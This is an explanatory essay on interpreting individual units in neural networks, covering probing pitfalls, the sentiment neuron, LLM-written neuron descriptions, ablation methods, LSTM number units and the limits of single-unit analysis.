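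The accuracy of a probe on the top-ranked units also depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by giving each probe the rankings from other methods. They used multilingual BERT, a transformer whose word representations have 768 units, and tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of them, as expected, every ranking beat a random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the others, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking could outperform a different probe with its own best ranking. Memorisation partly explained this, since the probe that was usually more accurate was also better at learning random labels for words.

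Antverg and Belinkov also ranked units without a probe, scoring each unit by the difference between its average values for two labels. This ranking usually did worse in the probing tests but was best at finding units the model used. For Spanish gender in layer 2, they shifted the top 50 units toward the average for the other gender. The model then predicted the same word in a different gender in 37% of cases and made some other error in another 12%. So the best ranking for predicting a feature may not be the best for finding units that affect the output.

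### The best of 4,096 units

In a large layer, the false positives described earlier can look convincing. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent units that carry no information about sentiment, and a researcher correlates each with the labels of 100 reviews. Each correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1 (one divided by the square root of the number of reviews). The largest of the 4,096 correlations, positive or negative, is on average about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so the expected best correlation is near 0.37.

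That would look like a discovery, because a cut-off on this unit would classify about 65% of the reviews correctly, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and bell-shaped activations. With 1,000 reviews, the expected best correlation falls to about 0.12. The number of units matters much less than the number of reviews. A layer of 512 units tested on 100 reviews would still have an expected best correlation of about 0.32.

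The most direct remedy is to pick the best unit on one set of reviews and measure only that unit on a new set. If the unit doesn't track sentiment, its correlation on 100 new reviews will probably fall to within about 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. Even a unit that does track sentiment will usually score somewhat lower the second time, because the search favours units whose first scores were raised by chance, so the second figure is the one to report.

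Shuffling the labels is another check that needs no extra texts. The researcher assigns the labels to the reviews at random, repeats the entire search and records the best correlation. Doing this a thousand times shows how large the best correlation tends to be by chance in this network. This is better than a formula because units are correlated with each other, so a search over 4,096 of them may amount to far fewer independent tests. The researcher has to shuffle labels between whole reviews, not single characters, because a unit changes slowly and 1,000 characters from ten reviews are much closer to ten observations than to 1,000.

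Neither check shows that training produced the unit, so the comparison with an untrained network is still necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. The paper also suggests resetting only one block of the network, or using a partly trained copy, to find out where the information comes from.

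### The sentiment unit

The best-known result of a unit search is very unlikely to be due to chance. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, without using any sentiment labels. The training data contained over 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes, and training took about a month. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input alters the recurrent weights, with a single layer of 4,096 units.

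To classify a text, Radford and colleagues ran the network through the whole text, applied tanh to each value of the final cell state and trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty on the result. OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units. On IMDB film reviews, the final values of one unit in particular formed two clearly separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

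A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Even with 1,000 balanced reviews, 92% accuracy would be more than 26 standard deviations above chance, so the number of units searched can't explain the result.

Radford and colleagues inferred that the unit contains almost all the sentiment information the network retains, but the comparison shows only that the other 4,095 units add little to this one. Those units might carry no information about sentiment or largely duplicate what this unit carries. An L1 penalty would favour a single unit in either case, as long as that unit had the cleanest signal.

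They also plotted the unit's value along six reviews, and it rose and fell with the tone of the text. They picked the six at random from 100 "high contrast" reviews, so the plots show the unit at its clearest.

In the generation experiment, Radford and colleagues held the unit's hidden value at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote reviews. The printed samples praise hammocks and trousers at +1 and complain about broken products and wasted money at −1, although some of the −1 samples also contain praise. One begins "Great little item" and then describes the trouble of attaching it to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggested that the praise in the −1 samples might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

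This establishes that the unit can influence the text the network generates, which no classifier could show. It doesn't measure how strongly the unit acts in normal operation, because hidden values never quite reach −1 or +1, and holding the unit at either value for a whole review is a stronger push than any that occurs normally. The paper prints ten samples but doesn't report how often the sentiment came out as intended. Fixing other units in the same way and scoring a few hundred samples would have made the result much more informative.

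Why the network represents sentiment this way is an open question, but Radford and colleagues suspected that the LSTM's unit-by-unit gating encourages local codes.

### Deleting the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) made the missing comparison in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They used the published weights of the Amazon network and trained new classifiers on four collections: short film reviews (SST and MR), customer reviews (CR) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). They split the texts into training and test sets themselves, so their IMDB figures differ slightly from those above.

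| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and raised it slightly on SST. Using only that unit lowered accuracy by about three points on the short texts and less than one on the long ones.

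They then removed units one at a time, starting with the highest classifier weight. On SST, accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit alone only when about 100 units were left. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units each, and most of these beat the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain this result. The comparison is a little unfair because a classifier with 100 adjustable weights has an advantage over one with a single weight, but the result is still strong evidence that information about sentiment is spread widely through the layer.

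However, such a unit has appeared in more than one training run. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and again found one unit with a dominant weight, but with the opposite sign.

In their last experiment, they added the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review and classified the review from the final cell state, using all the units. On SST, accuracy dropped from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". One added word barely changed accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30% and 53.17%. When the classifier instead used each unit's average over the whole text, accuracy on SST stayed near 89% with either word.

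This suggests that the final state mostly reflects the tone of the last few words or sentences. Radford and colleagues had noticed something similar and attributed it to the byte-level model. This is hardly a defect in a network that predicts the next byte, but "the sentiment of the review" is a misleading name for what the final state contains. The experiment used the whole state, so it doesn't show how much of this sensitivity to recent text comes from the sentiment unit.

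The two papers can seem to contradict each other because people use "the sentiment neuron" to mean at least three separate claims: that the unit suffices to predict sentiment, that the network depends on it, and that no other unit stores sentiment.

| Result | The unit suffices to predict | The network needs the unit | No other unit stores sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold on the unit gives 92.30% on IMDB | supports | does not test | does not test |
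| The unit alone loses about 3 points on short texts | supports, with a loss | does not test | weak evidence against |
| Fixing the unit changes the generated text | does not test | shows influence, not need | does not test |
| A classifier without the unit does about as well | does not test | does not test | contradicts |
| Most sets of 100 random units do better | does not test | does not test | contradicts |

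The column about need has no direct test, although people often cite the deletion experiment as one. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs only after the network had finished running. During the run, the unit's hidden value still fed into the gates of every other unit at every step, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from the sentiment unit. A direct test would hold the unit at a neutral value throughout the run and measure both the next-byte predictions and the sentiment information left in the other units. Researchers have done experiments of this kind on the two "number units" identified in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019).

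### Descriptions written by language models

One can also start from a unit, collect the inputs that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. Language models can now do this for every unit in a network. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces the approach in language models to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the transformer GPT-2 XL from text samples that strongly activated it.

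A unit's most activating inputs can't show that a description of the unit is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets. Only the dogs and the cat activate the unit, and "animal" fits all three pictures as well as "pet" does. Checking only whether pictures that fit the description activate the unit misses descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dog", which gets a perfect score. A measure that counts both kinds of error divides the number of pictures that fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do at least one of these. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

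Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by randomly removing or adding labels, which should lower the score of a correct description. Only five passed, including correlation and the overlap measure. Correlation failed when they used the common shortcut of calculating it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. They also recommend following the fresh-data rule by scoring a description on different inputs from those used to write it.

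Bills and colleagues used a mixture of top-activating and random text. They had GPT-4 predict a neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, then scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined 400 of these neurons and found an average correlation of 0.160, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variance. The data files list the five most activating passages first. A rule that uses no description, and predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 elsewhere, reached 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule, but a score that such a crude rule can exceed is weak evidence of how good a description is.

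Another popular test uses a language model to check whether marked tokens in a passage fit the description. In the stored tests Chen examined for GPT-2, the wrong examples usually had more marked tokens than the right ones. A rule that only compared the number of marked tokens with the number used for wrong examples reached 96.9% balanced accuracy, while the language models reached 83.8%.

The descriptions contain some information. When Chen gave a newer scoring model the real descriptions of the 400 neurons, its average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.017 when the descriptions were swapped between neurons. For 49 features of a smaller model, tested on new passages cut so that the position of the peak was uninformative, the figures were 0.331 and 0.013. Chen also found no evidence that the flaws change which features or methods score highest, though the test was not very sensitive.

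Swapping descriptions tests whether a score depends on the description, but not whether the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained transformers with randomly initialised ones. They used sparse autoencoders to extract directions that are each active on only a few inputs, then scored automatic descriptions of these directions. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. All of these results come from transformers, but the same controls apply to a recurrent layer. An automatic description of an LSTM unit should score well above both a swapped description and the best description of a unit in an untrained LSTM.

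## Removing units to test whether they matter

Ablation tests whether a network relies on a unit, whereas plots, searches and automatic descriptions relate the unit's activation to something in the input. The researcher fixes the unit at a constant and compares the network's score on a task with its score when the unit is left alone. A large drop suggests that the network relies on the unit, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researcher fixed the unit and what the task measured.

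### Setting up an ablation

A researcher could fix either the hidden value or the cell value of an LSTM unit. Only the hidden value reaches the rest of the network, so fixing it at every step cuts the unit off completely, even if the cell keeps storing information. Fixing it at a single step doesn't erase the memory, because the cell can restore the hidden value at the next step. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, researchers set both values to zero in groups of ten LSTM units.

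Silencing units at different times can also help distinguish those that take in information from those that retain it. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, researchers silenced groups of units in a recurrent network either while a stimulus was present or during a later delay.

The unit also needs a value to replace its own:

| Replacement | How to get it | Weakness |
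|---|---|---|
| Zero | no calculation | may be far from the unit's usual values |
| Mean | average the unit over many texts | a unit that is always near +0.9 or −0.9 never takes its mean |
| Resampled value | copy the unit's value from a random other input | may contradict the rest of the state |
| Optimal constant | search for the constant that does the least damage | takes extra computation and depends on the task |

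Ablation often sets a unit's activity to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. Using the mean instead isn't reliably less damaging. It did more damage than zero in the image classifiers that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) reports that zero and mean ablation ranked the layers of a language model similarly but gave different sizes of effect, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the size. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimal constant as the replacement value.

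Removing almost any units does some damage, so a drop in accuracy should be compared with the drop from removing random units. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found the 1% of units in each of seven transformers that responded most to it. Setting those units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. The average drop from removing the selected units ranged from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another.

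The comparison group should have the same number of units and, ideally, similar levels of activity, since setting a unit to zero has little effect if it was already near zero. The navigation study used the ten units least related to the agent's actions as its control. This is probably a weaker test than using random units, because the units it chose may not do much.

### Two units that store number

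In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), a team led by Yair Lakretz removed the units of a language model one at a time by fixing each unit's activation at zero. The network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The team tested whether the network made verbs agree with their subjects. After "the boys near the car", for example, the network is right if it gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Guessing would score 50%. The team generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

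Two of the 1,300 units stood out, both in the second layer, which feeds the readout directly. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
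| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowered it only on those with singular subjects, so the team called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Removing any other unit did not consistently bring accuracy close to chance on the hard sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. With 600 sentences, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so drops of 44 and 33 points are too large to be luck, even in a search through 1,300 units. The team also replicated its key findings in networks with different starting weights and settings.

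The singular unit's gates show how it works. At "boy", the forget gate clears the old cell value and the input gate opens to let in a negative one. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and passes that value to the hidden state. The unit's readout weights are negative for singular verbs and positive for plural verbs, so the negative value raises the score for "greets". The plural unit does the same for plural subjects.

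The observed gates differed from this ideal only on the word right after the subject, when the input gate had not fully shut. The team speculated that this helps with compound nouns such as "car doors", whose number depends on the second word.

This account is unusually complete, because it covers storage, writing, duration and use, whereas most activation plots establish only the first.

### A unit that tracks the clause

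The gates of the number units have to open and shut at the right words, which requires information about the structure of the sentence. To find the source of this information, the team trained a regression on all the hidden values to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. They chose the words so that this number did not simply rise with position in the sentence. The regression explained 85% of the variance on test data, and a small group of "syntax units" had exceptionally large weights.

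Removing this whole group did more damage than removing random groups of the same size (the team tried 1,000). The difference was significant on the natural sentences and on three of the four sets of hard sentences, and it just missed significance on the fourth (p = 0.052).

Only unit 1150 had activity that was easy to interpret. It rose from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply afterward, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its recurrent weights to the number units were also extreme. The team scaled every incoming weight by the sending unit's highest activity and measured how many standard deviations it was from the average:

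| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit (776) | Singular unit (988) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150's activation is positive, these weights push the number units' forget gates toward 1 and their input gates toward 0, so the units keep the stored number. When the activation turns negative after the verb, the weights push the gates in the opposite directions, and the units can store the number of a new subject.

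The evidence for this last link is weaker than the evidence for the number units, because it comes from weights and activity. The team removed each of the 1,300 units individually, and the effect of removing unit 1150 did not stand out. Other units may also help hold the gate values steady, or unit 1150 may contribute less than its weights suggest. Fixing the activity of unit 1150 and recording the gates of units 776 and 988 would distinguish these possibilities.

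### Number over short distances

When the verb came right after the subject, or after one or two plain adverbs ("the boy most probably greets"), removing any single unit did little harm. The network must therefore also store grammatical number elsewhere.

The team trained a classifier at the subject to predict the subject's number from the activity of the whole network except the two number units, then applied it to the later words of hard sentences. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for getting every case backward. The AUC stayed fairly high until the second noun, "cars", where it fell to about 0 because the remaining units now encoded the number of "cars" instead of the subject's. Classifiers that used only the cell of a long-range number unit kept a high AUC throughout.

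Ten units in the second layer had readout weights that separated singular from plural verbs, as the number units' weights did. Removing all ten, with or without units 776 and 988, lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing a random group of the same size (1,000 random groups, p < 0.01). Removing units only one at a time would therefore have revealed the long-range mechanism but not the one the network uses in simple sentences.

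The 2019 paper calls this short-range mechanism distributed. However, number could be read from single units in this group with an AUC above 0.9 while the network processed the noun, so the ten units may be closer to redundant copies than to a pattern that exists only in their combination. Removing single units can't distinguish these possibilities, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) explains for a similar result in a transformer. That paper tested for copies by rebuilding a layer's computation from a limited number of components. A few components would be enough if the units were copies, but the deeper layers needed about 256.

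The long-range units almost always held the right grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb, so the team suspected interference from the short-range units. If they were right, removing the ten short-range units should improve accuracy on the hard sentences.

Removing the singular unit had no visible effect on the natural test set, although it lowered the score by 33 points on sentences like "the boy near the cars". This is to be expected if such sentences are rare. If they made up 5% of the set, a 33-point loss on them would lower the overall score by less than two points. The unit can therefore be essential for one construction and matter little for most text. Removing the plural unit lowered the score on the natural set by 18.6 points, which makes sense because that unit also mattered when both nouns were plural and when only adverbs separated the subject and verb.

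### The same test on twenty networks

A result from one trained network might not hold for others. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the work on 20 Italian language models with the same design but different starting weights. They ranked the units of each network by how much damage each did when removed alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

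For plural subjects with a singular noun in between, every network's accuracy fell to chance after losing fewer than four units, and the average reached chance after losing two, about 0.15% of the 1,300 units. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had gate dynamics like those in the English model. Seven of these networks used one unit for both singular and plural, positive for one and negative for the other, whereas the English model had a separate unit for each. Removing three units also brought accuracy on grammatical gender close to chance.

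As Lakretz and colleagues removed more units, accuracy on these plural subjects fell below chance, because the networks had lost the subject's number and defaulted to singular verbs. Accuracy of 50% on one type of sentence is therefore a poor sign that a network has lost all information about number. A network that always chose the singular would score 0% on plural subjects and 100% on singular ones. Averaging the two scores avoids this error because it gives 50%, which is chance.

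The small number of units also led to a prediction. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store the grammatical number of "boy" and "farmer" at the same time. If its long-range mechanism can store only one number at a time, it should fail on "watches". On Italian sentences of this kind, the network's systematic errors took it below chance, while human readers stayed above chance. This strongly supports the unit-level account, which correctly predicted a failure that the original ablations had not tested.

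### Selective units in image classifiers

In the number experiments, the team found important units first and then worked out what they responded to. Researchers who go the other way, from a striking response to a claim of importance, are on weaker ground. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a measure of how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

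Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A value of 1 means the unit is active for only one class, and 0 means it doesn't distinguish between classes.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three image classifiers and compared the resulting damage with the units' selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the large ImageNet collection, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes and not for features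 such as edges or textures.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show how much removing a unit harms individual classes. Their classifier sorted photographs into 365 types of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. A unit's selectivity predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the drop in the worst-affected class well.

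Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates any effect, so the controls are important. When Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units in the same way, the worst-affected classes lost less accuracy. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way reduced that class's accuracy by over 40%, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. I don't think the two papers contradict each other, since a unit can matter a lot to one class and hardly at all to an average over hundreds.

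These correlations come from image classifiers, which have no memory and whose units are off at zero, so their values don't carry over to recurrent networks. But in recurrent networks, too, selectivity is not evidence of importance, and the task has to include the cases in which the unit should matter. Removing the singular unit had no visible effect on natural sentences, just as removing the bed unit caused only a 0.2% loss. Similarly, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that removing one group of units from a recurrent network impaired only the tasks with a delayed response.

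The kind of error matters as well as the number. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, trained an LSTM with 128 hidden units to repeat words as sequences of speech sounds. Most single removals left the error rate under 20%, but removing unit 49 raised it to as much as 80%. The damaged network was stopping too early rather than losing stored words, so it made more errors on long words and lost its usual advantage on final sounds.

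Ablation also can't show that a network had to learn the solution it uses. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study that penalised class selectivity during training and showed that image classifiers don't need selective units to perform well. A unit may be essential in one trained network and have no equivalent in another that does the task equally well.

### When a backup hides a unit's role

If two units carry the same information and either is enough, removing one has no effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy makes single-unit ablations hard to interpret. Removing a group of units helps only if the group contains all the copies.

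Removing one part of a network can also change how much other parts contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of a language model, the effect of another attention layer increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such compensation in many models, but it was imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components already oppose a unit's signal in the intact network, and that this opposition disappears along with the signal when the unit is removed, without anything new switching on. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a second, which responds to the first, subtracts 1. Removing the first unit lowers the score by only 2, although it contributed 3.

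Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing the signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it has for a statement with the opposite truth value. A backup that switches on should show a threshold, whereas a constant opposition should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later directions in four language models, 68 changed approximately in proportion. A plain ablation tests only one value of the signal, so trying several is more informative than choosing between zero and the mean as the replacement.

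A recurrent network can also compensate for an ablation, because a later step can rebuild what the researcher removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a looped model in which removing one direction during the second loop left all 42 correct answers intact, while removing ten left only six. The same problem arises in an LSTM if the ablation lasts for only one step.

### When the damage comes from an unnatural state

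Removing a unit by fixing its value can also overstate the unit's importance, because the fixed value does more than delete information. Li and Janson call the additional effect *spoofing*. The new value can make the network respond as if it had received a different input, or combine with the other units' values into a state that never occurred in training.

They estimated the size of the spoofing effect by comparing the usual methods with optimal ablation. This replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which also removes all information about the input. For the median component of GPT-2 small, on a task about identifying a name in a sentence, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. By this measure, most of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. The components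 were attention heads and whole blocks of a transformer, so the share due to spoofing may be very different for an LSTM unit.

Resampling can still put the network in an unnatural state, even though every value it uses is natural for that unit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from one state on the edge and the second from another can produce a state at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues show that this is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computation, but that it can also activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The resulting behaviour may seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

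In a recurrent network, the fixed value also enters the gates at the next step, so one unnatural state can lead to another. This could have inflated the results for the number units. The singular unit takes a strong value only for singular subjects, so setting it to zero after "the boy near the cars" may leave both number units nearly inactive, which is unusual just before a verb. But spoofing alone would not easily explain why the damage depended on the subject's number, or why the gates and readout weights are also consistent with these units carrying number. Independent evidence of this kind makes ablation much more convincing.

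### A recurrent network that plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) designed an ablation that keeps the network closer to its natural states. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid of units with shared weights, one unit for each square of the board.

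The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, which held the network's plan. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value at a square represents a plan to push a box right from there later. The other 37 channels mostly held short-term information, such as the next move.

To test this division, they set a channel's previous hidden value to zero and let the network recompute the channel's value from the current observation and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next.

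| Channels without memory | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row is a control, and it shows that the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the values in the channels to make the network take a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels, slightly more often than with an earlier probe (82.5%).

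Because the channels were readable, the researchers could also interpret the weights between them. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Others make competing directions suppress each other. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four other training runs.

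Reading individual channels worked here, but no single channel holds the plan. The labels are also approximate. A regression on the board and the future moves predicted the box channels with a correlation of 0.66 and the channels that combine several directions with a correlation of 0.48. The second figure is not far above the 0.40 for channels the researchers couldn't label. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the regression used only simple yes-or-no features.

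The network's memory also works differently from that of the number units. Replacing the forget gates with their means at the start of each move reduced the number of levels solved by only 2.66%, while replacing the hidden state with its mean left none solved. The plan persists mostly because the recurrent weights rewrite it at each step, so a plot of the forget gates, which was informative for units 776 and 988, would show little about how this network keeps its plan.

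## Why single units can miss a computation spread over many

Two units are enough to show how plotting or removing one unit at a time can mislead us about a memory that recurrent weights maintain, such as the Sokoban network's plan.

### A memory that neither unit holds

Take a network without gates or squashing that receives no further input, so that $h_t = W h_{t-1}$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

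At each step, a unit's new value is three quarters of its old value plus a quarter of the other unit's. Suppose an earlier input left the state at (2, 0).

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 2 | 0.25 |
| much later | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All the network does here is store the number 2, as the sum of the activities of units 1 and 2. Plotted separately, unit 1 looks like a fading response to the input and unit 2 looks like a slow rise, so someone might well give them different names and functions.

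Unit 1 isn't even a reliable measure of the stored value. If a value of 3 enters through unit 2, the state goes from (0, 3) to (0.75, 2.25) after one step, leaving unit 1 at half of what it was for the smaller value. Unit 1 becomes more reliable with time because the difference between the units halves at every step, and after seven steps each unit is within 1% of half the total. A researcher who sampled only late steps would find that both units track the stored value almost perfectly, and might conclude that each unit holds its own copy.

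Ablation rules out the copies but can lead to another mistake. If we hold unit 2 at zero, unit 1 loses a quarter of its value at each step, going from 2 to 1.5, 1.125 and 0.84, and falls to 0.11 after ten steps. The same happens if the value starts in unit 2 and we hold unit 1 at zero. The value decays because the ablation interrupts the exchange between the units that keeps their sum constant. So the network needs both units, but it would be wrong to conclude that unit 2 stores the value, because the memory is already complete at step 0, when unit 2 is at zero.

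### Changing the coordinates

The example is a case of a general fact about linear recurrent networks. Let

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t, \qquad y_t = V h_t$$

and choose any invertible matrix $Q$. If we define a new state $h'_t = Q h_t$, then

$$h'_t = (QWQ^{-1})\,h'_{t-1} + (QU)\,x_t, \qquad y_t = (VQ^{-1})\,h'_t$$

A network with these adjusted weights produces exactly the same outputs as the old one for every input sequence. But its units are combinations of the old units, and we can choose the combinations freely.

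With $Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, the two units of the new network are the last two columns of the table. The recurrent matrix becomes

$$QWQ^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now unit 1 stays at 2, unit 2 halves at each step, and neither affects the other, so removing unit 2 does not harm the memory.

These two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, but only one has a local code for the stored value. What a unit appears to do in a linear network therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe the network. A random rotation of a 512-unit state would spread a perfectly local code over all 512 units without changing any output.

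*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) applies this argument to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. It concludes that asking whether a unit is interpretable only makes sense if the architecture makes that unit's axis special. The paper calls such axes a *privileged basis*.

### How far gates and squashing fix the coordinates

Most networks in this field aren't linear. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) acts on each unit separately, so the argument doesn't hold for networks that use it. If two units are both at 1, applying tanh to each and then adding gives 1.52, while adding them and then applying tanh gives 0.96. Rotating the state would therefore require a different kind of network, in which tanh acts on mixtures of units. A uniqueness theorem for plain tanh networks shows that, under mild assumptions, the input–output behaviour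 determines the weights up to reordering the units and flipping their signs.

When a network has spare units, removing one can understate how much the network relies on the signal that unit carries. *Parameter symmetries determine representational geometry in overparameterized nonlinear networks* describes weight changes, including duplicating units, that alter a network's representation but preserve its function exactly. If we replace a unit with two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same, but removing one copy deletes only half of the original unit's signal.

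Gates favour local codes for information that the network must clear, as well as for information that must last. Suppose an LSTM stores one fact in the sum of two cells and another in their difference. If the cells are at 1.2 and 0.8, the sum is 2 and the difference is 0.4. Clearing the sum while keeping the difference means changing the cells to 0.2 and −0.2. The forget gates would have to multiply them by about 0.17 and −0.25, but a gate can't be negative, so the network would have to recompute the difference and write it back. If each fact had its own cell, forget gates of 0 and 1 would be enough. Facts that the network must clear at different times are therefore easier to keep in separate cells, and the number units of the English LSTM are a local code of this sort.

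I think this objection defeats the strong claim that units in a gated network are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units, but that they often don't. According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), networks trained on structured data provably learn the underlying variables, but only up to a linear transformation. Such a transformation can spread each variable over every unit, which is a reason to look for directions rather than single units.

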